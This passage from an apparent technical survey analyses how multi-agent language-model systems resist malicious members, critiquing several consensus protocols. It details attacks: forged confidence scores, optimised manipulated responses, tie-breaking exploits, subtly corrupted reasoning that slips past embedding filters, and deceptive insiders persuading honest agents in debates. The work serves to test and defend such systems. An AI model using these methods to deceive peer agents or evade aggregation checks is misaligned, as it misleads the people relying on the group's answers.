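The same problem affects the paper's broader claim that language-model agents tolerate two to three times as many malicious members as traditional agents. The traditional agents in that comparison gave answers supplied by the researchers. The language-model agents faced a weaker model that often answered correctly, so the two kinds of agents did not face the same opposition.

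The experiments show that a good confidence score can pick out one correct agent among six mistaken ones, which a majority vote can't do. This helps when agents make mistakes, but showing that the method resists malicious agents would require a different test.

### What one forged score can do

Suppose six honest agents hold the right answer with a confidence of 0.9, and a malicious agent gives a wrong answer and claims a confidence of 1.0. On a complete graph, each honest agent sees a neighbour with a higher score and adopts the wrong answer, so the attack succeeds in the first stage. Removing that stage would not help:

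| Rule | Six right agents at 0.9 | One malicious agent at 1.0 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average confidence (CP-WBFT) | 0.9 | 1.0 | Wrong answer |
| Highest total confidence | 5.4 | 1.0 | Right answer |
| Plain vote | 6 | 1 | Right answer |

Sixty honest agents reporting 0.9 would lose in the same way. The group is safe if the honest agents also report 1.0, because then no agent adopts a neighbour's answer, the averages tie, and the answer with the most supporters wins, as in a plain vote. The mechanism therefore can't be relied on to tolerate even one malicious agent that lies about its confidence.

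If the system only adds up the confidence scores and skips the adoption stage, each malicious agent can have no more weight than one fully confident agent. Malicious agents still have an advantage when honest agents are unsure. On a hard question, four honest agents might each report 0.5, for a total of 2. Three malicious agents claiming 1.0 each would beat them with a total of 3, although the honest agents would have won a plain vote by four to three.

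No formula can remove the problem entirely, and the reason is similar to the argument about the three generals. Suppose one agent answers A with a confidence of 1.0 and six answer B with 0.9. The one agent may be honest and right while the six are mistaken, or it may be lying while the six are right. A rule that uses only the answers and the claimed scores has the same inputs in both cases, so it must pick the same answer in both and be wrong in one of them.

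The solution is to base the weights on information that an agent can't simply assert. The hidden-state probe might provide this if a trusted party runs every agent's model and computes the scores. That could work for a company that runs all its agents on its own machines, but not for a group that admits agents run by outsiders, who could make up the internal numbers they report. Even with a trusted party, an attacker could search for wrong answers that score well.

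### The retest

Lee and colleagues ran the missing test. Most of their groups had seven agents: four honest agents on a strong model, two on a weaker model, and one malicious agent. In every round, the malicious agent repeated a stored answer that a weak model had given to a different question, and claimed a confidence of 1.0.

On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the average accuracy of all seven agents on the complete graph fell from 61.9% to 0%. The strong honest agents had been right 78% of the time and the weaker ones 62%. On a graph with fewer links, where some agents may not hear the liar directly, average accuracy fell to 21.0%, but the majority was still wrong on every problem. The complete graph had given the best results in the original test because every agent could hear the most confident one, but here those same links spread a lie to the whole group at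 once.

Better models did not solve the problem. In the GPT-5.6 Sol test described earlier, three malicious agents cut the four honest agents' accuracy on HMMT-25 competition problems from 100% to 10%. Under CP-WBFT, an agent switches to a neighbour's answer whenever the neighbour's confidence score is higher, so it makes no use of its ability to check the neighbour's work.

The final accuracy over all seven agents was 5.7%, which is four sevenths of 10%. So on the problems where the honest agents survived, they kept the right answer while the malicious agents kept wrong ones. The honest agents had probably also reported full confidence on those problems.

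### Letting the receiver do the scoring

In Lee and colleagues' alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, an agent's claims about its own confidence have no effect. Each agent does the following:

1. It answers the question alone, then uses its own model to score that answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer. The scoring prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently, compare the results and output one number.
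4. It lists the neighbours whose answers scored below its own, and discards up to f of them, starting with the lowest.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and revises its own. The prompt tells it to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes that answer is correct.
6. It scores its revised answer, and the exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds, six in these experiments.

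Suppose f is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8. It scores its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Four of these are below 0.8, so it discards the lowest three and keeps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. Had it scored its own answer 0.15, it would have discarded only the 0.1. An unsure agent therefore keeps more of its neighbours' answers, including any from malicious neighbours, than a confident agent does.

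This method adapts the earlier filter for numbers but removes answers only from the low end of the list, since a high score is supposed to be good. As a counterpart to the earlier guarantee about the honest range, Lee and colleagues prove that any surviving answer scores at least as high as the lowest score the filtering agent gave to a reliable agent's answer. The proof works when the filtering agent is itself reliable. An agent that scores its own wrong answer at 0.1 will keep a malicious answer that it scores at 0.2, even if it scored every reliable answer at 0.9.

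Scores are also only as reliable as the model that assigns them. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent with a wrong answer may give right answers low scores, filter them out and stay wrong.

### Graphs that keep information moving

As with the filter for numbers, discarding messages can split honest agents into groups that ignore each other, even in a network with many links. For example, suppose seven agents form two groups, agents 1 to 3 and agents 4 to 7. Every agent is linked to all the others in its group, and three more links join the groups: 1 to 4, 2 to 5 and 3 to 6. Removing any two agents leaves the rest connected, but no agent has more than one neighbour in the other group. If every agent can discard one message, and each group gives the other's answer a lower score than its own, the agents discard every message from the other group. *Robustness of Complex Networks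 with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes the same kind of deadlock among agents that filter numbers, and uses a stricter property called robustness to rule it out.

A graph is *r-robust* if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The graph above is only 1-robust. A complete graph of seven agents is 4-robust, because the smaller of any two such groups has at most three members, each with at least four neighbours outside it. It is not 5-robust, because when the groups have three and four members, no agent has more than four neighbours outside its own group.

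Four is the highest value possible with seven agents, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to reach it with the fewest links. One can link five agents to one another and connect each of the other two to four of those five. This takes 18 links, compared with 21 in the complete graph, so the models have fewer answers to read and score overall.

For the filter on numbers, the 2012 paper shows that honest agents converge if the graph is (2f + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than f malicious neighbours. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) adds that convergence fails on some 2f-robust graphs. The filter can remove f numbers from each end of an agent's list, so the agent needs 2f + 1 numbers from outside its group to ensure that at least one remains. Lee and colleagues require only (f + 1)-robustness because their filter removes at most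 f answers, all from one end. With seven agents, the condition for numbers allows f = 1, while theirs allows f = 3, the value they used.

The lower requirement gives a much weaker guarantee. After filtering, at least one agent's information can still reach everyone else, directly or through others, but that agent may be malicious, and honest agents may no longer receive each other's answers. In a complete group of seven with three malicious members, each honest agent has three honest neighbours and three malicious ones. If one honest agent is overconfident in its own answer and finds the malicious answers even more convincing, the filter removes its three honest neighbours' answers and keeps the three malicious ones, even though the graph meets the (f + 1) condition.

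### Results and their limits

The table shows the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after communication on the complete graph. In every row except the last, the group also had two weaker honest agents. The starting figures differ slightly because each mechanism had its own runs.

| Problems | Strong honest model | Malicious agents | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
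| 100 from MATH | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Self-Anchored Consensus clearly did better against this attack. The comparison doesn't include a plain vote, so it is less clear whether the method did better than something simpler. On HMMT-25, the four honest agents started with the right answer to every problem, so a plain vote would have beaten the three malicious agents every time and scored 100%. Six rounds of scoring and revising lowered the score to 93%.

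The extra computation makes this comparison look worse. The earlier count of 91 model calls, against seven for a plain vote, applies only if an agent scores all its neighbours' answers in one call. The scoring prompt in Lee and colleagues' appendix handles one answer at a time. With that prompt, the method would need 14 calls at the start and 56 in each round on a complete graph, or 350 in all.

On the 100 MATH problems, the honest agents' majority answer was correct 78% of the time after six rounds, slightly below the 81% that a strong agent achieved alone. The method limited the damage there, but the group gained nothing from working together. On MATH-500, the honest majority was correct 74.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a strong agent alone, though a plain vote might have produced some of that gain too.

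The attacker was also much better suited to disrupting CP-WBFT than Self-Anchored Consensus. It claims a confidence of 1.0, which exploits the weakness of CP-WBFT. Self-Anchored Consensus does not use claimed confidence, so the same agent only contributes an answer to the wrong question. A receiver that can solve the problem should have little trouble giving that answer a low score.

The experiment described earlier, in which Lee and colleagues replaced the weaker honest agents with malicious ones, suggests the same thing. On the complete graph, the honest majority under Self-Anchored Consensus was right on 86.7% of problems with one malicious agent, 83.3% with two and 93.3% with three. With only 30 problems, the differences could be chance. But the weaker agents' honest mistakes may also have been harder to reject than the attacker's stored answers, since the mistakes at least addressed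 the right question.

An adversary designed to attack Self-Anchored Consensus would try to earn a high score from the receiver. One easy method would be to run the honest agents' model on the problem many times and submit its most common wrong answer. Receivers built on that model would be prone to the same mistake, so their independent check might confirm it. If several malicious agents submitted that answer, it would also look like the emerging consensus. Lee and colleagues used only the stored-answer attack and list this as a limitation.

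The experiments also covered only groups of seven and nine agents, on questions whose answers a program can check. The nine-agent groups had six strong agents, two weaker ones and one malicious one. The honest majority was right on 86.7% to 90.0% of problems with Self-Anchored Consensus and on 23.3% to 43.3% with CP-WBFT, depending on the graph. In tasks that involve tools or longer conversations, the receiver would have to judge work that it can't easily redo.

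More capable attackers have done considerable damage. In *Persuasion from Within*, a trained insider reduced honest agents' accuracy in debates from about 68% to 32.3% under an adapted version of CP-WBFT and to 36.8% under Self-Anchored Consensus. Wang and colleagues found that responses optimised against a surrogate system could defeat existing aggregation rules in up to 100% of cases.

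## Comparing free-text answers by similarity

Suppose ten agents each write a paragraph on whether a company may cancel a contract. Eight honest agents reach the same conclusion in different words, and two malicious agents submit identical wrong paragraphs. A program that counts identical answers gives each honest paragraph one vote and the malicious paragraph two, so the malicious answer wins. A manager agent could merge the paragraphs instead, but it is a language model, and a malicious paragraph might persuade it.

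An aggregation rule can also compare the meanings of paragraphs by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers described earlier. If each embedding is drawn as an arrow, the similarity is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The arrows for paragraphs with the same meaning should point in nearly the same direction, so a rule can choose the paragraph closest to many others. This works only if honest answers are closer to one another than to any harmful answer.

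### Scoring answers one at a time

An earlier rule handles free text without comparing the answers to each other. It comes from DecentLLMs, the system with evaluator agents described above, which Jo and Park published in July 2025. Worker agents answer in parallel, and evaluators give each answer 0 to 20 points on each of five criteria: contradicting facts, inventing facts, ignoring the instructions, ignoring the context, and faulty logic. The system combines the evaluators' scores using the geometric median and selects the answer with the highest total.

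DecentLLMs replaces protocols in which a leader proposes one answer and the other agents accept or reject it. On 100 multiple-choice problems, it got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two leader-based rules. For those two rules, Jo and Park assumed that the leader always proposes the worst answer that could still gather enough votes. They did not compare DecentLLMs with a plain vote, which would have been possible on multiple-choice problems.

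The paper has no theorem about the quality of the chosen answer. It assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest, and the geometric median only limits how far a minority of extreme marks can move the result. That guarantee is weak because marks are already confined to a scale from 0 to 20.

The simulated attackers were crude. Malicious workers inserted advertisements into their answers and changed numbers at random, while malicious evaluators gave full marks to the malicious answer and zero to the others. In an example with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer when there were up to six malicious evaluators, but it chose the malicious answer when there were seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority.

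A minority can win if its marks are identical and the majority's are spread out. Each evaluator's marks pull the geometric median towards them with equal force. Seven identical sets of marks hold the median in place with a combined force of seven, so eight honest evaluators can move it only if they pull in nearly the same direction. Honest evaluators often disagree too much for that. In this example, their totals ranged from 0 to 39 for the malicious answer and from 52 to 100 for one of the correct answers.

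A simpler rule, taking the ordinary median of the totals, would probably have worked. An honest majority keeps the median within the range of honest totals. On the published marks, the malicious answer would have received 39 and the two best correct answers 66 each.

### Role-prompted and optimised attacks

In November 2026 Wang and colleagues tested DecentLLMs and four other existing aggregation rules against much stronger attackers. In their systems, a manager splits a task into subtasks and sends each one to a group of ten agents with the same role. The ten agents answer independently, the aggregation rule produces one answer to the subtask, and the manager combines the subtask answers into a final answer. The test covered 500 tasks, 100 each in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. On each task, two agents in one of the four groups were malicious.

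Some attackers had only a role prompt describing their goal. Others used response manipulation attacks (ReMA), the method described earlier, which refines messages on a private copy of the system. The table gives the share of tasks with a wrong final answer, averaged over the five subject areas. In both optimised rows, the attacker could read the honest responses and knew which model the manager used. SecMAS is the researchers' own rule.

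| Attack | DecentLLMs | SecMAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Role prompt | 8% | 0% |
| Optimised, aggregation rule unknown | 52% | 0% |
| Optimised, aggregation rule known | 92% | 1% |

A tester who used only role prompts would have found that DecentLLMs withstood 92% of attacks, but it withstood only 8% when the attacker knew the rule and optimised its responses. Knowing the rule accounted for 40 percentage points of that drop. Reading the honest responses mattered much less, since an attacker that knew the rule and the manager's model still succeeded on 87% of tasks without seeing them.

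The other existing rules did no better. In some settings, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against the version of CP-WBFT that relies on agents' stated confidence. When the manager only summarised the responses, the attacker caused a wrong answer on 61% of news tasks, even without knowing the rule, the manager's model or the honest responses.

SecMAS failed on five of the 500 tasks (1%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.4% to 2.3%) in the hardest setting, where the attacker had a description of how SecMAS works and optimised against it. Without an attack, SecMAS's answers were about as close to the correct ones as the other rules' answers were.

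### How SecMAS chooses an answer

SecMAS adapts Krum, a 2017 rule for combining updates from many computers that train one machine-learning model. It embeds all N responses in a group and gives each one the score

S = sum of its cosine similarities to the N − f − 2 responses most similar to it.

The response with the highest score wins. With ten agents and f = 2, each response's score is based only on its six closest neighbours and excludes the other three.

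Suppose every pair of honest responses has a similarity of 0.8, so each honest response scores 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. Two malicious agents submit identical text with a similarity of s to every honest response. Each malicious response scores 1 + 5s, which is higher than 4.8 only if s is above 0.76. The attackers therefore have to write something almost as similar to the honest responses as those are to each other. If honest responses vary more, with a similarity of only 0.5, s has to be just over 0.4.

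Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee along these lines. The argument for ten agents and f = 2 runs as follows:

1. Assume that every honest response has a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct answer. Any two honest responses then have a similarity above 1 − 4ε to each other, because √(1 − cosine) behaves like a distance and the two distances to the correct answer add up.
2. An honest response ignores three others. At most two of those are malicious, so at least one is honest, and all six counted neighbours are at least as close as that one. Every honest response therefore scores above 6 × (1 − 4ε).
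3. A malicious response can win only with a score at least that high. At most one of its six neighbours is malicious, so it must have a similarity above 1 − 4.8ε to at least one honest response.
4. That honest response is itself close to the correct answer. Adding the two distances gives the malicious response a similarity above 1 − (1 + √4.8)²ε to the correct answer.

In general, the similarity of the winner to the correct answer is above 1 − C²ε, where

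C = 1 + 2 × √((N − f − 2)/(N − 2f − 1)).

For ten agents and f = 2, C is about 3.19 and C² about 10.2. A malicious response may still win, but only if it resembles the correct answer.

How useful this is depends on how small ε can be. The theorem describes honest responses by a spread parameter σ and assumes that, for every ε between 0 and 1, each honest response has a similarity above 1 − ε with a probability greater than

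1 − exp(−ε²/(2σ²)).

The guarantee then holds with a probability above 1 − N × exp(−ε²/(2σ²)).

Suppose a designer wants the winner's similarity to the correct answer to be above 0.5 with 90% probability. That is a modest target, since the wrong answers that attackers wanted in these tests already had a similarity of about 0.3 to the system's normal answers. Setting 1 − 10.2ε to 0.5 gives ε = 0.049. Setting 10 × exp(−ε²/(2σ²)) to 0.1 then gives

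σ = 0.049/√(2 ln 100) ≈ 0.016.

At that spread, 99% of honest responses would have a similarity above 0.95 to the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues plot the similarities of honest responses but do not give a value for σ. The nearest published figure is the average similarity between the system's final answers without an attack and the correct answers, which was about 0.78. If half of the honest responses fell below 0.78, σ would be at least 0.19, more than ten times the required value. The theorem's lower bound would then be below −1, the lowest value a cosine can take, so it would guarantee nothing. Responses to single subtasks may be closer to their correct answers than final answers are, but they would have to be far closer for the theorem to apply. The evidence that SecMAS resists attack is therefore experimental.

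The choice of f shows a similar gap between theory and experiment. With two malicious agents, SecMAS was vulnerable when f was 1 but resisted them when f was 2, 3 or 4. Higher values barely affected answer quality, so Wang and colleagues suggest setting f to N/2 − 1 (4 for a group of ten) when the number of attackers is unknown. But C then rises to 5, and meeting the same target would require σ to be below 0.007.

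### Certifying a verdict and the reasoning behind it

A rule can also combine vote counts with embeddings. *Hierarchical Certified Semantic Commitment for Byzantine-Resilient LLM-Agent Collaboration* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) describes one such protocol, H-CSC, whose commit rates appeared earlier as an example of abstention.

In their main test, ten agents judge whether some evidence supports a claim about the climate, refutes it or is insufficient. Each agent submits one of these three verdicts along with its reasoning. H-CSC then works as follows:

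1. It groups the submissions by verdict and takes the largest group. If that group has fewer than 2f + 1 members, which is five when f is 2, the round ends without a decision.
2. Within the group, it looks for a core of at least 2f + 1 submissions with similar embeddings, all within 0.65 radians (37 degrees) of a central one.
3. If it finds a core, at least 2f + 1 agents sign a certificate for the verdict and for a summary of the core's embeddings.
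4. If it finds no core but the verdict leads by at least one vote, they sign a certificate for the verdict alone. Otherwise the round ends without a decision.

A certificate that covers the embeddings should give a later reader more information than the verdict alone, because it shows that the signers also gave similar reasons. On 50 claims with two malicious agents, H-CSC issued such a certificate in 74% of rounds when the attackers could not see the honest submissions and in 72% when they could.

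These certificates require all honest agents to compute exactly the same numbers, because the agents sign a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any digit of the input changes. But when Xu and Ounis recomputed the embeddings in another software environment, some values differed by up to 0.00000036. Rounding removes most such differences, although values near a rounding boundary can still round to different numbers.

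### Two attackers and a tie

In one round, the honest agents voted five to three that the evidence was insufficient. Both malicious agents voted "support".

| Verdict | Honest votes | All votes |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | 5 | 5 |
| Support | 3 | 5 |
| Refute | 0 | 0 |

H-CSC breaks ties in a fixed order, with "support" first, so it selected the "support" group. The group had the required five members, and their embeddings were close enough to form a core. The protocol certified "support", which was the minority view among honest agents and wrong according to the dataset. The certificate was formally valid, with five different signers, three of them honest.

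Winning this vote outright would have taken three attackers. The two in this round needed only a tie, because step 3 of the protocol did not check the lead. Only the fallback in step 4, which Xu and Ounis had presented as the weaker kind of certificate, had that check. The two attackers could not see the honest votes, so they produced the tie by luck. An attacker that can see the votes could produce one deliberately whenever the tie-break order favours its verdict.

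Requiring a lead of at least one vote for both kinds of certificate fixes this. When the attackers could not see the honest submissions, this requirement lowered the commit rate from 90% to 88%, and the only commit lost was the wrong one. When the attackers could see them, the rate stayed at 92%.

The same outcome can still occur in another way with a lead of one. If the honest agents split four for "insufficient", three for "support" and one for "refute", two attackers can vote for "support" and make it win five to four. Because two attackers can add at most two votes to a lead, only a lead of at least three guarantees that the verdict also leads among honest agents. Requiring a lead of three lowers the commit rate to 72% when the attackers cannot see the honest submissions and, as described earlier, to 64% when they can.

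The embeddings do not let H-CSC commit in more rounds. To guarantee the honest majority's verdict from the core alone, H-CSC would need a core of at least seven of the ten agents. The other verdicts would then have at most three votes in total, so the lead would be at least four, and a vote count would approve the verdict anyway. Xu and Ounis prove that, with both safeguards in place, H-CSC commits in exactly the same rounds as a certified majority vote that requires a lead of three. The embeddings can therefore only add information to the certificate.

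### An attack suite that missed the filter

In August Xu and Ounis withdrew their interpretation that the embedding check had kept attackers' submissions out of certified cores. They had based it on a result in the June version, in which none of the attackers' submissions entered a certified core when attackers could see the honest submissions.

The attack generator told every malicious agent to argue for a different verdict from the one most honest agents held. H-CSC groups submissions by verdict before it compares any embeddings, so the malicious submissions usually landed in a losing group, where the embedding check never examined their text. A check that accepted everything would have produced the same result. None of the 100 malicious submissions from agents that could see the honest ones gave the leading honest verdict, while 22 of the 100 from agents that could not see them did so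 by accident.

The suite therefore tested the vote count and the certificates but not the embedding check, which was the distinctive part of the protocol. Testing that check requires an attacker that votes with the honest majority and corrupts only the reasoning.

### Honest spread against attack displacement

The August version adds attackers of this kind, which keep the honest verdict and cite only real evidence. Some quietly change the scope of the conclusion, for example by widening a time span or turning a possible cause into a definite one. Others replace the reasoning with an argument that the evidence does not support. Half of the attackers also have instructions to imitate the honest agents' vocabulary, style and length.

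In a pilot with ten claims, 35 of 40 attacks entered the certified core, and all ten certified results included corrupted reasoning. A GPT-4o judge that did not know which submissions were attacks rated 32% of the attacks as clearly problematic, compared with 2% of the honest submissions.

Part of the failure came from a mismatch between the published rule and the code. The rule requires every member of the core to lie within 0.65 radians of one central submission, but the code also accepted chains in which each submission is close to the next. For example, it would join four submissions in a line at 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 radians, although none of them lies within 0.65 radians of all the others. Of the 20 attacks with replaced reasoning, 15 entered the core, but only seven lay within 0.65 radians of the honest centre. Correcting the code would stop some of these attacks, but it would do little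 about changes of scope, since 15 of the 20 attacks that changed the scope lay within the radius anyway.

The larger problem is that honest agents differ more from each other than the attacks differ from them. In the pilot, the median honest submission was 0.53 radians from the centre of the honest group, and a tenth were beyond 0.99. The median attack was 0.58 to 0.85 radians from the centre, depending on the type of attack. A filter wide enough to keep 90% of honest submissions would therefore admit more than half of the attacks of every type. A larger test with 50 claims gave nearly the same result, requiring a radius of 0.94 to keep 90% of honest submissions.

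Xu and Ounis then compared several filters, each set to reject 5% of honest submissions. The ranges below cover attackers with and without the instruction to imitate honest agents. They gave the judge only the ten pilot claims.

| Filter | Scope changes caught | Replaced reasoning caught |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0–2% | 6–8% |
| Word overlap | 38–40% | 68–80% |
| GPT-4o judge | 10–30% | 40–50% |

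The word-overlap filter collects the words that appear in more than half of the other submissions and measures how closely a submission's words match that list. It needs no model, and every agent computes exactly the same result, so it avoids the rounding problem. It probably does better because embedding models learn to ignore differences in wording, and these attacks change little of what embeddings represent well, such as topic and overall stance.

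Word overlap is not a secure filter, because an attacker could copy the honest agents' vocabulary and reverse the relation between the words. For example, "A causes B" and "B causes A" have identical word lists. Xu and Ounis say this is the next attack to test.

They also conclude that no semantic filter can work on agents that vary this much, whether it uses embeddings, logical entailment or a judge. That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The judge caught as many as half of the attacks with replaced reasoning, and word overlap caught more, so some measures separate the two groups better than others. The results do show that tightening the radius of an embedding filter will not help.

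Certified embeddings may still have a modest use after the decision. An auditor who has the certificate but not the original submissions could compare the certified embedding with a later summary of the group's reasoning. The auditor could catch 29% of summaries with replaced reasoning and 10% of those with a changed scope, while rejecting 5% of faithful ones. With a certificate that recorded only the verdict, the auditor would catch none of the altered summaries, because they all kept the verdict.

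### Stricter output formats

A designer can also reduce the spread of honest answers by restricting what agents may write. Xu and Ounis gave agents the same eight tasks in three formats and again measured distances in radians from the centre of the honest answers.

| Format | Distance that includes 90% of honest answers | Median attack distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in up to 120 words | 0.68 | 0.67 | −0.01 |
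| Fixed fields, no prose | 0.63 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Answer in up to six words | 0.44 | 0.69 | +0.25 |

The attacks were about equally far from the centre in all three formats, but the honest answers moved closer together. Their median distance from the centre fell from 0.43 to 0.02 radians. With short answers, the typical attack lay well outside the range of most honest answers.

The reversal is a limited success for embeddings. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the embedding filter caught only 50% of attacks on short answers, compared with 38% on free text. Many of the short answers were also nearly identical strings that a program could compare directly, so the short format largely made this a problem that vote counting can solve again. The test was small, with 16 attacks per format, and used cruder attacks than the main experiment.

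### Why the two studies reach different results

SecMAS stopped almost every attack, while the embedding check in H-CSC stopped very few. This is probably mainly because the attackers tried to change different things, although the rules also differ in their details.

The attackers in the SecMAS tests were meant to make the final answer wrong. For attacks with a chosen target, the researchers generated target answers that differed substantially from the correct ones. For other attacks, the model guiding the attacker's search scored results higher the further they were from the correct answer. Both methods favour large changes in meaning, which an embedding can detect. Although the attacker had information about how SecMAS worked, its goal kept it from using small changes.

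The attackers in the August tests of H-CSC did not change the verdict. They could do harm with a small edit, and their submissions stayed among the honest ones.

The published similarities fit this explanation. When they are converted to angles, the normal final answers in the SecMAS study lay about 0.7 radians from the correct answers and about 1.25 radians from the attackers' targets, so the attackers had to move the answers far. In the H-CSC pilot, the median attack was at most 0.85 radians from the honest centre, within the range of normal honest disagreement. The two studies used different embedding models and reference points, so the angles can be compared only within each study.

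SecMAS might well fail against the subtler attack. It always returns one agent's complete response, and its theorem allows a malicious response to be selected if it resembles the honest ones. An attacker could write a typical honest answer and change only a dosage, a deadline or the word "may". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may succeed, particularly when honest responses vary in quality.

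A tester can check for this weakness before simulating any attacker. The tester collects honest answers to the same question, makes the smallest edit to one of them that would cause real harm, and measures whether the edited answer is further from the others than they are from each other. If it is not, a rule based on that similarity measure cannot reliably reject it.

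## Persuasion in debates, from instructed to trained adversaries

A similarity rule compares answers that agents have already written. In a debate, agents read each other's arguments and may change their answers, so a malicious agent can persuade the honest ones before any rule counts or compares the answers.

### How one agent can move a debate

In *Persuasion from Within*, three honest agents and one malicious "insider" debate a multiple-choice question. In round 1, each agent writes an answer and a short argument without seeing what the others write. In rounds 2 and 3, each agent reads the others' messages from the previous round and answers again. The honest agents then read the round 3 messages and submit their final answers, which decide the outcome by majority. The insider has no vote, so it can win only by persuading the honest agents.

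In this invented example, the right answer is B and the insider argues for D.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | B | B | C | D |
| Round 2 | B | B | D | D |
| Round 3 | B | D | D | D |
| Final answer | D | D | D | no vote |

The insider first convinces Agent 3, which already had the wrong answer. Agent 2 then reads one message for B and two for D, one of which comes from an honest agent. By the end, Agent 1 reads three messages for D and none for B. The insider had to persuade only Agent 3 without help, because the agents it won over then argued for D too.

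Debate can lower accuracy even without an attacker. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that models often switch from right to wrong answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and that accuracy can fall even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debate among copies of one model often did worse on hard benchmarks than a single model working alone. So when a debate under attack loses accuracy, the attacker may not have caused all of the loss.

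### Instructed adversaries

Amayuelas and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024. In each debate, two honest agents and one adversary, all built on the same model, argued for three rounds. The adversary's prompt gave it a wrong answer to defend and repeated that answer every round. The test used 100 questions each from general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, and ran each set five times. It covered five models, all now badly dated.

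These are the results for the questions about misconceptions. Agreement is the share of honest answers that matched the adversary's.

| Model | Honest agents' accuracy, first → last round | Agreement with the adversary, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% → 28.3% | 22.7% → 62.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.5% → 33.5% | 18.8% → 51.7% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 55.2% → 39.3% | 23.5% → 42.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 48.2% → 38.5% | 24.6% → 42.3% |
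| GPT-4o | 66.6% → 65.3% | 33.6% → 23.2% |

With GPT-3.5, the two honest agents lost about half of their right answers during the debate and moved closer to the adversary's answers. The published agreement rates imply that they did not move closer to each other, since they gave the same answer on 72% of questions in the first round and 69% in the last.

GPT-4o looks almost immune to persuasion, but its adversary often failed to give a wrong answer. On the general-knowledge questions, the GPT-4o adversary gave the right answer 33% of the time in the first round and 16% in the last. This drop probably explains the odd result mentioned earlier, in which the vote's accuracy fell by 6 points while agreement with the adversary fell by 10. The honest agents' own accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 83.5%, so the vote got worse mostly because the adversary voted for wrong answers more often. Since the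 honest agents and the adversary always shared a model, this test can't measure how well GPT-4o would resist a more determined adversary.

Amayuelas and colleagues count the adversary's vote, which does harm even if it persuades nobody. Suppose each honest agent is right with probability p, independently of the others. Three honest agents produce a correct majority with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

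Suppose three agents decide by majority vote, and each is independently right with probability p. If an adversary that is always wrong replaces one of them, the vote is correct only when both remaining agents are right, which has probability p². For p = 0.8, the vote's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 64.0% even if no agent changes its answer. The main losses reported in the paper, which range from 10% to almost 40%, combine this effect with persuasion.

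The researchers also tried a stronger adversary that drafts several arguments and sends the one that another model picks as the most convincing. With GPT-3.5, the vote's accuracy on the misconception questions fell by 32.4 points between the first and last rounds, compared with 25.6 points under the earlier adversary. With GPT-4o, it fell by 5.0 points, whereas it had risen by 2.6 under the earlier adversary.

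Simple remedies did little. In debates of up to nine rounds, honest agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not return to the right one. Warning honest agents that others might try to confuse them helped most models but not all.

In *When Collaboration Fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues also placed an instructed adversary inside a debate. *Persuasion from Within* reproduces both methods against newer agents that answer 68.9% of questions correctly without an attack. The 2024 method lowered their accuracy to 57.8% and the 2026 method to 56.4%. A tester who saw only these two results might reasonably conclude that the group copes fairly well with one malicious member.

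### One deceptive agent in a mixture of models

In a mixture of agents, the aggregator decides alone, so a deceptive agent in the layer just before it has to convince only that one agent. Wolf and colleagues compared two kinds of deceptive agent there. A "promoter" has the same instructions as an honest agent but receives a wrong answer to argue for. An "opposer" also argues against the right answer and doesn't have to stick to the passage.

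The table shows accuracy with one deceptive agent in the second layer, when every agent except the aggregator could read the whole passage. All aggregators are versions of Llama 3.1.

| Size of aggregator | No deceptive agent | One promoter | One opposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| 70 billion | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| 405 billion | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |

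Testing with only the promoter would have revealed little wrong with the two larger aggregators. The loss of 48.5 points described earlier came from a harder setting, in which the passage was split among the agents, the aggregator was different, and the opposer ignored the first layer's responses. Even that result may overstate the group's robustness, because Wolf and colleagues gave the honest agents the right answer instead of having them work it out.

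Deception also spread through honest agents. Three opposers in the first layer lowered the 70-billion-parameter aggregator's accuracy to 23.2%, although all three agents between them and the aggregator were honest and knew the right answer. With three opposers in the second layer instead, the aggregator's accuracy was 64.2%. Wolf and colleagues explain that opposers in the second layer read the honest responses from the first, which weakened their deception. When the opposers did not receive those responses, they did more damage in the second layer than in the first.

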